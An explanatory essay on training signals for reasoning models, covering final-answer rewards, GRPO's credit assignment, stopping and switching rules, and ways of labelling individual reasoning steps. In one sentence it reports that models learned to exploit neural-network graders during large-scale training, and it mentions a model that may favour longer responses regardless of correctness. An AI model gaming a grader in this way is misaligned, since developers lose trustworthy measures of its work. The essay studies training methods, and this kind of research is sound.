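# Training signals for failed or inefficient reasoning, and why they are hard to specify

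## How reasoning models are trained, and what a final-answer reward leaves out

A training signal is any number or label that a training procedure uses to make some behaviour of a model more or less likely. For language models that solve problems, the usual signal depends only on whether the final answer is right. Developers would often like a signal that also shows where an attempt went wrong, whether the model should have dropped an approach earlier, or how much of its work was unnecessary. Such signals are hard to specify, and the reasons start with how the training works.

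A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to scaling up this stage about a million-fold. Developers have since shifted towards further training pre-trained models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and a score determines which ones it learns to produce more often.

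A reasoning model is a language model that has had this further training and writes out its reasoning at length before giving a final answer. An attempt is everything the model writes and does on one problem, including the final answer. A step is a part of an attempt that someone judges separately, such as a line of algebra, a paragraph or a call to a search engine. There is no agreed way to divide an attempt into steps, so anyone judging steps must first decide where each one starts and ends.

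### A reward for the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a simple rule checked each result. In mathematics the rule compared the final answer with the known one, and in coding it ran the program against test cases. The model also earned reward for putting its working inside designated tags, but nothing else about the working affected the reward. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to grade the reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training.

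This is an outcome reward, meaning one that depends only on the final answer or result, although the bonus for tags departs slightly from that definition. The company ran 10,400 updates, each using 512 attempts at 32 questions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The model's written reasoning also changed, although nobody had trained it directly. Attempts grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its own derivations and tried alternatives. In one trace, on an equation with nested square roots, it stops, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. So an outcome reward can teach a model something about noticing and repairing failure, but only very indirectly, as the arithmetic of the update shows.

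### How one number reaches every token

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. The standard algorithm before it, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt is likely to turn out. GRPO does without that model by comparing several attempts at the same question. It turns the reward of each attempt into a score, known as the advantage:

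advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. A right attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an attempt that attempt's score. The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely in the context where they occurred and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.

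The same formula gives quite different scores as the number of right attempts changes:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Score for every token of a right attempt | Score for every token of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a strong push. The original GRPO formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a token in a 10,000-token failure is penalized a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token failure. DAPO, a later variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, divides by the total length of the group instead.

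The top row of the table, where all eight attempts are wrong, matters most for learning from failure. Each reward equals the mean, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. This happens often. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, and a model with a 1% chance will do so about 92% of the time. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained a small model on text-based household tasks and on a simulated shopping site. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed in 9 of the 16 household groups and 14 of the 16 shopping groups. DAPO discards such groups and keeps only those with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

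Discarding these groups is reasonable given the formula, but it also discards information about how the attempts differed. In one household group where all eight attempts failed, the model in one attempt had found and opened the fridge and the microwave and picked up a potato, all useful moves for the task. That attempt received the same outcome reward of zero as the other seven. Only a small penalty in the training software for invalid commands still distinguished steps in that group.

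### The credit-assignment problem

Groups with mixed results do produce a signal, but it doesn't separate the good steps in an attempt from the bad ones. In the group of eight above, one attempt might spend 4,000 tokens on a substitution that leads nowhere, then solve the problem by another route in 1,000 tokens. Because the answer is right, all 5,000 tokens get +1.73, and the update encourages the fruitless substitution as strongly as the route that worked. Another attempt might set up and work through the problem correctly but drop a minus sign near the end. All of its tokens get −0.58, including the thousands that were correct.

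In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy criticized training on a final-answer reward as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model can work for minutes and receive a single mark, which carries at most one bit of information, and training then applies that bit to the whole attempt. A person who has just solved a problem, Karpathy said, would go back over the work and identify which parts went well and which did not.

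The credit-assignment problem, working out which decisions deserve credit or blame for a result, is much older than language models. Fan and colleagues quote Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asking in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among "the multitude of decisions" behind it. The number of decisions has since grown. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives about 500 tokens as typical for an easy school problem, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the AIME. Attempts by models that use tools are longer still, averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-engineering setup.

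The chance of success at any point in an attempt is the probability that the model will end correctly if it continues from there. *OPPO* (2026) defines the ideal credit for a token as the change in this chance from just before the token to just after it. Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start, because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

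With some invented values for the two attempts above, the comparison looks like this:

| Stretch of the attempt | Chance of success, before and after | Ideal credit | GRPO score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right attempt: the dead end | 0.25 to 0.10 | −0.15 | +1.73 |
| Right attempt: the change of approach | 0.10 to 0.60 | +0.50 | +1.73 |
| Right attempt: the remaining work | 0.60 to 1.00 | +0.40 | +1.73 |
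| Wrong attempt: sound setup and working | 0.25 to 0.90 | +0.65 | −0.58 |
| Wrong attempt: the dropped minus sign | 0.90 to 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.58 |
| Wrong attempt: the final answer | 0.05 to 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.58 |

The last two columns are on different scales, so the useful comparison is between their signs. The ideal credits sum to +0.75 for the right attempt and −0.25 for the wrong one, the same values GRPO starts from before it divides by the standard deviation. GRPO therefore starts with the right total for each attempt but distributes the credit wrongly within it. The chance of success has to be estimated, which takes many further samples or another model. Either way, the estimate applies to one particular model, since a stronger one might easily recover from a position where a weaker one would fail.

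Outcome rewards work despite these problems because much of the error averages out. If a certain dead end lowers the chance of success, it will appear disproportionately in wrong attempts, and over enough samples the negative updates will outweigh the positive ones. But the training signal is noisy. *OPPO* points out that a score that is constant along the attempt spreads the randomness of the final result over every position, whereas a good token-level score would concentrate the signal on the positions that mattered. Zhang calls the constant score a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts, which seems fair, since more irrelevant tokens share the credit or blame as attempts get longer.

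### Failure and wasted effort are different questions

Someone building a better training signal needs to know both whether an attempt has failed and whether its current approach is a poor use of effort. Either problem can occur without the other. The attempt with the dropped minus sign failed, but its approach was good and it needed only one corrected line. An attempt can also be correct at every step and ten times longer than necessary. The two problems are easy to confuse because any effort that follows a fatal mistake is wasted.

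An outcome reward contains information about failed reasoning but very little about wasted reasoning. The information about failure comes only at the end of an attempt and is spread thinly across its steps, but more samples help to extract it. More samples don't help with a detour from which the model always recovers. Such a detour doesn't change the chance of success, so even ideal credit assignment would give it zero credit, and training would not consistently discourage it. The main exception is the length cap, because an attempt that reaches the cap before answering counts as wrong. DeepSeek's cap was 32,768 tokens for most of the training and 65,536 after that, which leaves plenty of room for detours. A developer who wants more pressure against waste has to add it, for instance with a length penalty, and then decide how much to penalize each token.

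In a classic puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether dominoes can cover the remaining squares. They cannot, because the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one black square and one white. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li et al., 2025) reports that a person reached this argument in 166 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632. The model counted and recounted the colours, and at one point it wrongly claimed that the numbers of black and white squares were balanced but still concluded that the covering was impossible. A reward that checked only the final answer would score both attempts equally.

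That example comes from a larger comparison of model traces with think-aloud records, in which people voice their thoughts as they solve a problem. The first version, in November 2025, compared 54 human records with about 170,000 traces from 17 models and concluded that people monitor their own reasoning while models mostly continue without doing so. A revision in November 2026, by which time the collection covered 18 models, compares 1,346 human and 450 model traces on the same 30 problems, which makes the evidence much better matched. It draws a narrower conclusion and reports that most of the behaviours the researchers looked for, including checking, are more frequent in the model traces.

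Models fall short in when they check their reasoning. They check individual steps and overall progress much less on loosely structured problems, such as dilemmas and case analyses, than on well-structured ones, while people check about as much on both. Models also check less in attempts that end in a wrong answer. Compared with right attempts, their checking of individual steps falls by 71% and their assessment of overall progress by 44%. In people, the share of reasoning spent on monitoring and managing their own thinking rises from 17% in right attempts to 25% in wrong ones. Much of that rise consists of remarks about their own limits, such as not being good at this sort of problem.

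Kargupta and colleagues think the pattern fits the training, because models check themselves on problems where the answer can be recomputed, and these are also the problems where outcome rewards are available. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. A hard problem might cause both the missing checks and the wrong answer, and neither a written trace nor a spoken commentary fully records the thinking behind it. One experiment suggests that the more capable models have useful habits that they fail to apply unprompted. Instructions derived from successful traces raised the stronger models' accuracy from 59.0% to 64.3%, but lowered the weakest group's accuracy by 3.6 points.

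The study also found that model traces stay almost equally coherent whether the answer is right or wrong, which makes failure hard to spot by reading them. Human reasoning, by contrast, becomes noticeably less coherent when it is going wrong.

The natural response is process supervision, which gives feedback on the individual steps of an attempt. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version that used a process reward model, a model trained to score steps. Karpathy told Patel that process supervision had not replaced final-answer rewards because checking a final answer is a simple comparison, while there is no obvious automatic way to give partial credit for a partial solution.

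## Deciding what counts as failure or inefficiency

Anyone who wants to score the steps of an attempt must first decide what a low score means. Failure can mean that a step is false, that the current approach cannot work, that this particular model is unlikely to succeed from here, or that success is no longer worth the computation it would take. Even on small problems, some of these can be true while others are false, so a training signal built for one can be badly wrong about the others.

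### Four meanings of "failed"

An obvious way to find positive whole numbers x and y such that x² = 61y² + 1 is to try y = 1, 2, 3 and so on, checking each time whether 61y² + 1 is a perfect square.

A solver doing this might write that 61 × 3² + 1 = 540. The correct value is 550, but neither number is a perfect square, so the search continues as it would have without the error. A grader who declares the attempt a failure at that line has found a real error but misjudged its effect on the attempt.

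Now suppose the solver tries the odd values of y first. It calculates 61y² + 1 and gets 62, 550, 1,526 and so on, none of which is a square. Every step is correct, but the approach cannot work, because for odd y, 61y² + 1 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, and squares leave only 0, 1 or 4.

Trying every y in order can work, but the smallest solution is y = 226,153,980 and x = 1,766,319,049. At 20 tokens a line, a model writing out this search would need about 4.5 billion tokens, roughly 70,000 times the longest attempt DeepSeek allowed when it trained R1-Zero. A model that just keeps counting therefore has practically no chance. A model that can apply the standard continued-fraction method for such equations could start from the same few lines, switch to that method and finish within a page or two. The chance of success from the same partial attempt therefore depends heavily on which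 model continues it.

A model that can run code could instead use a short program to do the whole search, which would succeed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of computer time and how much anyone wants the answer.

| What "failed" means | What settles it |
|---|---|
| A step is false | The text, checked against arithmetic or logic |
| The approach cannot work | The problem, and a decision about what belongs to the approach |
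| This model is unlikely to succeed from here | The text, the model and its token limit |
| Success is not worth the remaining cost | The chance of success, a value for the answer and a price for effort |

Only the falsity of a step depends on the text alone. Whether an approach can work also depends on where someone draws the boundaries of the approach. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis et al., 2026) sorts all the attempts a model could make at a problem into approaches, such as induction or telescoping for a problem about a sum. It calls an approach viable if at least one attempt in it is correct, and separates this from how often a given model succeeds with the approach on a given budget. The distinction is useful, but the same attempts can be sorted in many ways. If the answer is an even number, trying odd numbers first is not viable when the approach is defined as searching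 only the odd numbers, but it is viable when the approach is defined as searching all the numbers. Labeling an approach as unworkable therefore involves a guess about what the solver would have done next.

### What logic rules out

The remainder argument ruled out the odd numbers in one line, but no test can tell for every approach whether it is hopeless. A program can search for a proof of a statement by going through all possible proofs in order of length. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, so the search is hopeless exactly when there is none. A test that could always tell a hopeless search from an unfinished one would therefore determine whether any given statement is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. The same is true of the usual axioms for arithmetic,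 provided they are consistent.

The same limit applies to searches for whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has whole-number solutions. The equation with 61 belongs to a special case for which a complete method exists.

These results apply only to a test that must answer every case, always be right and work for searches of any length. A test that drops any of these requirements can still be useful. For example, the remainder argument shows that some searches are hopeless and leaves the rest undecided. If the length of a proof is capped, a computer could in principle check every candidate, although there would usually be far too many to check in practice.

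More importantly for training, a developer can estimate the chance that a given model will succeed within a given number of tokens by sampling fresh continuations of the partial attempt. With 100 continuations, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, and if all 100 fail, the true chance is probably below about 3%. This doesn't show whether the approach could ever work, but a developer deciding how to spend a limited budget often doesn't need to know that.

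### The value of more work

Whether to keep working on a problem depends on how much a solution matters as well as the chance of finding one. A 2% chance might justify a great deal of work on an important theorem and almost none on a homework exercise. The standard way to make this precise is the value of computation, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed for game-playing programs in the late 1980s. Their 1989 paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision, like a move on the board, with its own benefits and drawbacks.

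*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision if the solver performs that computation and continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. A solver should stop when no available computation has positive value. Past effort doesn't affect this value because the solver cannot recover it.

*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) applied an approximate version of the rule to the board game Othello. The program kept choosing the computation with the highest expected net benefit until none had a positive one, and it skipped any computation that could not change which move looked best. It won six of eight games against a standard search to depth six while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. Eight games are too few to judge playing strength well, but the reduction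 in positions examined is large. Unlike free-form reasoning, however, the program had a numerical estimate for every position and statistics on how further search tended to change those estimates.

Estimating the benefit of more work by a language model requires more than its chance of success. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that the usual estimate from completions forecasts how the attempt will end, but a decision to stop also depends on the answer the model would give now. Suppose 90% of completions end correctly from each of two positions. If the model's current answer is right 90% of the time at the first position and 30% of the time at the second, further work adds nothing to accuracy at the first and 60 percentage points at the second. A signal based only on completions would score both positions the same.

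The benefit of further reasoning also depends on what the solver is trying to achieve. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) argues that when people fail quickly on a hard question, they may have judged that more work had little value, even if they understood how hard it was. It also notes that if a model favours features of longer responses regardless of correctness, continuing can still have value under its objective after the expected gain in accuracy has become small. An observer who cares only about accuracy would consider that extra reasoning wasteful.

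Stating the tradeoff between tokens and points explicitly may not fix this. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites evidence that when several questions share one token budget, reasoning models respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth.

### A worked stopping problem

A small example with invented numbers shows how much a stopping rule has to assume. A model is working on a problem with an approach that is viable with probability 0.6. If the approach is viable, each block of work solves the problem with probability 0.2, and if it isn't, no block ever will. A block costs 0.03, a solution is worth 1, and stopping without one is worth 0. (A reward for declining to answer would make stopping worth more and bring the stopping point forward.)

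The first block is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 before its cost, so the model should start. Each block that produces nothing is evidence against the approach. By Bayes' rule, after n empty blocks:

probability that the approach is viable = (0.6 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.6 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.4)

The next block is worth 0.2 times this probability. The model should therefore continue while the probability is above 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15. The table shows the same calculation for an approach that starts with a probability of 0.9.

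| Empty blocks so far | Viable, starting from 0.6 | Worth of next block | Viable, starting from 0.9 | Worth of next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.066 | 0.75 | 0.149 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.55 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.028 | 0.49 | 0.098 |
| 17 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.17 | 0.034 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.028 |

A model that starts with a 0.6 probability that its approach is viable should stop after ten blocks without success, or after eighteen if it starts at 0.9. Doubling the penalty per block to 0.06 reduces the stopping point in the 0.6 case from ten blocks to six. A stronger model, with a 0.4 chance of success per block on a viable approach, should also stop after six blocks in the 0.6 case, even at the original penalty. Its failures are better evidence that the approach is at fault.

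The starting probability, or prior, is difficult to account for because no record of the attempt contains it. Two attempts could contain the same ten empty blocks, but because their priors differ, it could be right to stop one and continue the other for eight more. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) proves a similar result for planning systems that repeatedly refine an action. It constructs pairs of cases in which the record of progress is identical but the best stopping point differs, so any rule based only on the record must get at least one case in each pair wrong.

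A developer can estimate the prior from how often an approach has worked on similar problems, but someone has to decide which problems count as similar. The estimate can be rough. If the true prior is 0.6 and the model gives up only after eighteen blocks, its expected net return falls from 0.34 to 0.28. If the true prior is 0.9 and it gives up after ten, the return falls from 0.70 to 0.65. Even with these losses, a roughly calibrated rule does far better than never trying.

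The example is also unusually easy because the model needs to look only one block ahead. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows that rules that look one step ahead tend to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. It also proves that stopping is optimal if such a rule would stop now and in every situation that further work could lead to. That condition holds in the example, since another empty block only makes the approach look worse.

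A step score that requires an immediate gain fails when the benefit of a step comes later. Suppose a proof needs a lemma that takes one block and adds no reward by itself, after which a second block finishes the proof with probability 0.5. A solver that looks only one block ahead calculates a penalty of 0.03 and no gain, so it stops. If it looked two blocks ahead, it would calculate a penalty of 0.06 and an expected gain of 0.5, so it would continue. The general rule in *Learning When to Think* (2026) is to stop only if the current result is worth at least as much as the best later result minus the penalty for reaching it. Much of mathematics consists of lemmas that become useful later, so a score that requires immediate gains will often penalize good work.

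Full planning is not a practical alternative in general either. Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that several basic versions of the problem of allocating deliberation are NP-hard or worse, so no known efficient method solves every case. A solver that tried to choose its computations perfectly could easily use more computation choosing them than it saved.

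### Restarting without a diagnosis

One way to limit wasted time does not require judging the attempt. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied randomized algorithms that always give a right answer when they finish but take an unpredictable amount of time. The user can stop a run at any point and start again with new random choices.

Restarting a search can save a lot of time when running times vary widely. Suppose a search takes one minute with probability 0.1 and 1,000 minutes otherwise. It takes about 900 minutes on average without restarts, but only ten if the user restarts it after every unsuccessful minute. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that when the distribution of running times is known, it is optimal to use the same well-chosen time limit for every run, though for some distributions the best choice is to have no limit.

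If the distribution is unknown, they recommend runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with every two runs of one length followed by a run twice as long. The expected total time exceeds that of the best strategy for the known distribution by at most a logarithmic factor, and no other strategy can guarantee a much better bound. Choosing each time limit t at random, with probability proportional to 1/t², works about equally well.

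A restart strategy drops runs without establishing that they have failed. It does well on average, even though some of those runs would have finished a moment later. That makes it attractive where failure is hard to recognize, but it relies on two conditions that language models don't always meet. It must be possible to tell when a run has succeeded, which is the case for a computer-checked proof but often not for an ordinary answer. The runs must also be independent, because restarting doesn't help if a model returns to the same unworkable approach every time.

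How independent a model's attempts are depends on how developers trained it. Choraria and colleagues compared base models, which have only had pre-training, with versions trained to follow instructions, in three model families. In every family, the base model scored higher on a measure of how many distinct kinds of response a model gives to one question. Some of this variety was different ways of being wrong, especially for the base models. Still, an instruction-trained model is less likely than a base model to produce a really different response when it tries again.

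### When failure is a reason to switch

So far, the alternatives to continuing have been stopping or starting again. A model can also try a different approach to the same problem, so the value of continuing depends on what other approaches are available. In the stopping example, suppose a second approach had the same initial 0.60 probability of being viable as the first. After a single empty block, the first approach's probability would have fallen to 0.55, so it would be right to switch if switching took no extra compute.

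*Know Thy Reasoner* gives a condition for when switching helps. A model picks approach i with probability πᵢ and succeeds with it with probability θᵢ. If it fails, it switches with probability ρ to one of the other approaches at random, and otherwise tries the same one again. Over two attempts, the gain from switching compared with always staying is:

gain = ρ × Σ πᵢ (1 − θᵢ)(average success rate of the other approaches − θᵢ)

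The product πᵢ(1 − θᵢ) is the probability that the model chose approach i and failed, so approaches with higher failure rates get more weight. Switching helps when a failure is evidence that the current approach is worse than the alternatives.

Suppose one approach to a problem succeeds 60% of the time and another succeeds 10% of the time. A model that always switches approach after a failure solves the problem within two attempts with probability 0.64, whichever approach it tries first. If it stays with its first approach instead, the probability is 0.58 for a model that picks the better approach 60% of the time and 0.71 for one that picks it 80% of the time. The break-even point is about 69%. A reward for switching after failure would therefore improve the first model and harm the second, even though both usually pick the better approach.

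The result is algebra about a simplified model. It covers only two attempts, ignores partial progress lost by switching, and assumes that the language model detects its failure. Choraria and colleagues did not test it, because identifying a real change of approach in a written trace is difficult. A language model that writes "Wait" may be changing its approach or repeating the same reasoning.

The researchers did test a related choice, between making 16 independent attempts and spending part of that budget on refining a few promising openings. On 1,024 very hard mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen-3 4B solved 90% at least once with independent attempts, but only 64% with refinement. For the instruction-trained version of Nemotron-3 30B, refinement raised the share from 50% to between 64% and 69%, depending on the method. The researchers conclude that refinement suits models whose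 attempts are less varied. The evidence tends to support this, but the base version of OLMo-3 7B also gained from refinement, and Nemotron improved partly because it kept running out of tokens in the baseline.

### Foresight and hindsight

Stopping or switching can be a good decision and still turn out badly. In the stopping example, a model is right to give up after ten empty blocks, even though the approach is viable in 14% of such cases. If a trainer later learned which approaches were viable, perhaps from someone else's solution, and graded each stop by its outcome, about one in seven correct stops would count as a mistake. Detours raise the same difficulty, since a trainer who knows the solution can easily see which exploration was unnecessary.

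Length can mislead in the same way. Hay and colleagues describe a solver choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The solver can simulate the uncertain option, but each simulation subtracts a small amount from its reward. While the simulated successes and failures stay about equal, the evidence favours neither option and another simulation is worthwhile. They can stay about equal for any length of time, so even an optimal solver will occasionally deliberate for very long. However, the expected number of simulations cannot exceed the value of knowing the uncertain option's true success rate divided by the amount each simulation subtracts.

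An outcome reward is also a judgement in hindsight, but over enough attempts the luck averages out and better decisions earn more. Adding a correction based on something the model could not have known can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the trainer in the stopping example adds a penalty of 0.05 for every block spent on an approach that turned out to be unviable. The penalty applies only to wasted blocks, but the model doesn't know in advance which approaches are unviable. Its best response is therefore to give up on every approach sooner, after six empty blocks instead of ten, and its chance of solving the problem falls from 54% to 44%.

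Judging the decision by what the model knew at the time would avoid this distortion. But the trainer would then have to estimate how promising the approach looked at that point, and that estimate again depends on the prior, which no record of the attempt contains.

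## Labelling the steps of an attempt

A developer can get step labels from people, from completions (fresh continuations sampled from a partial attempt) or from a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output). The developer then usually trains a process reward model on these labels to score new attempts without repeating the labelling. The three sources measure slightly different things, and they differ more on hard problems.

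### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first comprehensive comparison of step labels with final-answer labels. The comparison used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained a false statement, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The labels therefore don't distinguish false statements from approaches that cannot work.

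Step-by-step supervision made little difference to the answers but more to the reasoning. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. That share fell to 3.5% when a reward model trained on step labels chose among 96 attempts by the second model, and to 4.4% when the reward model was trained only on final answers. This second reward model's scores agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. So a model can learn quite a lot about steps from answers on easy problems, although Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

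Annotators often disagreed, even about grade-school arithmetic. The 19.8% is an average over annotators. It would be 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both annotators marked it wrong, and 31.7% if one annotator's mark was enough.

OpenAI collected far more labels the following year for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It released them as PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 attempts at 12,000 problems. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Labellers knew the final answer but saw no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route.

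Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. The main text describes a positive step as correct and reasonable, a negative step as incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step as ambiguous, for instance because it is valid but a poor suggestion. The summary of the labelling instructions differs slightly. It defines a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and says a positive step must also make progress towards the solution. Under that definition, the neutral label gives some information about wasted effort. However, the researchers got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which removed that information from the score.

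An early phase of the project showed how hard it is to deal with slow progress when labelling one step at a time. Labellers judged several candidates for each next step, and the attempt continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Attempts often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". No single step was a mistake, so the labellers had no clear point at which to stop. This phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. For the rest, the researchers generated whole attempts in advance and ended the task at the first negative step.

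Labelling stopped at the first mistake for two reasons. The first was to keep the comparison with final-answer labels simple. For a correct attempt, both kinds of label indicate that every step is right, and for a wrong attempt the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. The second was to limit the labelling work, since without an answer key, deciding whether an attempt is correct takes about as much work as finding its first mistake. The cut-off also avoids having to decide whether a line that follows validly from a false one counts as correct. But it leaves almost no examples of a model noticing a mistake and repairing it.

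To learn more from each label, the researchers mostly chose attempts with a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model. Only 14% of the labelled attempts reached a correct final answer, although 73% of the steps were correct.

The reward model trained on PRM800K then selected one attempt per problem from 1,860 candidates, and was right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The two models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which every method used the same attempts and the large reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

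Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains most of the apparent conflict with the GSM8K result. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 attempts, and in OpenAI's experiments, too, a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of final-answer supervision. This explanation is plausible, but the OpenAI study also used harder problems and different models. It tested only how well a reward model selects finished attempts, and did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the attempts.

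### Labels from completions

Human labels are expensive, and competition mathematics needs skilled labellers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure that needs only the final answer to each problem:

1. Take an attempt at the problem and split it into steps.
2. Cut the attempt off after the first step, and have a model write eight completions from there, each ending in an answer.
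3. Compare the eight answers with the known one.
4. Give the step a hard label of 1 if any of the eight is right and 0 if none is, or a soft label equal to the proportion that are right.
5. Do the same after the second step, and so on to the end.

The method defines a good step as one from which the model can still reach the right answer. Wang and colleagues used it to label about 170,000 attempts at GSM8K problems and 270,000 at MATH problems. They trained their reward model on the hard labels, which fit easily into ordinary language-model training. When they used its step scores for reinforcement learning, Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when they used a reward model that scored only the whole attempt.

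The labels need no annotators, but they take a lot of computation. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attempt with ten steps needs 80 completions, eight for each step. If each completion is about as long as the text it replaces, the completions contain about 36 times as many tokens as the attempt. An attempt of 23,000 tokens, the average for DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME, would need about nine million tokens of completions if it had 100 equal steps.

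### What eight completions get wrong

A step gets a positive hard label if at least one completion from it succeeds. If n completions are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the step gets this label with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success after the step | Probability of a "correct" label, 8 completions | Probability of a "correct" label, 32 completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
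| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99.9% |

If a step is wrong but the model repairs the mistake in 30% of its completions, the method will label the step correct 94% of the time. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that only 5% of completions from there succeed, the method will label the step wrong 66% of the time. The label therefore depends on how good the model is at repairing mistakes and finishing problems, as well as on whether the step is correct.

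More completions cannot fix both errors. Going from eight to 32 reduces the chance of rejecting the right step on the hard problem from 66% to 19%, but it makes the method almost certain to label the repaired mistake correct. A stricter threshold has the opposite effect. If the method required at least four successes out of eight, it would label the repaired mistake correct only 19% of the time, but it would almost always reject the right step.

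Small error rates also add up over an attempt. Suppose the first five steps are all correct and the chance of success after each is 30%. Each step has a 6% risk of being mislabelled, but the risk that at least one of the five is mislabelled is 26%. Any such error puts the first mistake in the wrong place. Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule, but with eight completions their standard error can be as large as 18 percentage points.

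In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from eight completions with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. Labels from seven Qwen models matched the human ones on between 61.0% and 66.5% of steps. Larger models did not do better. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters matched on 63.1% of steps, and a mathematical model with 1.5 billion matched on 65.5%. The calculation above would suggest this result, since a stronger model finishes more problems but also repairs more mistakes.

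### Labels from judge models

A judge model reads the problem and the attempt and decides whether each step is correct. It doesn't need to finish the attempt, so its labels should depend less on how hard the remaining work is. But it needs to recognize mistakes, which is a different skill from solving problems.

The standard test of that skill is ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 attempts in which human annotators marked the first wrong step or found no mistake. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A model's score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy at locating the first mistake in flawed attempts and its accuracy at accepting attempts with no mistakes. A model must therefore do well on both, since one that accepted 95% of the sound attempts but located the first mistake in only 4% of the flawed ones would score 7.7.

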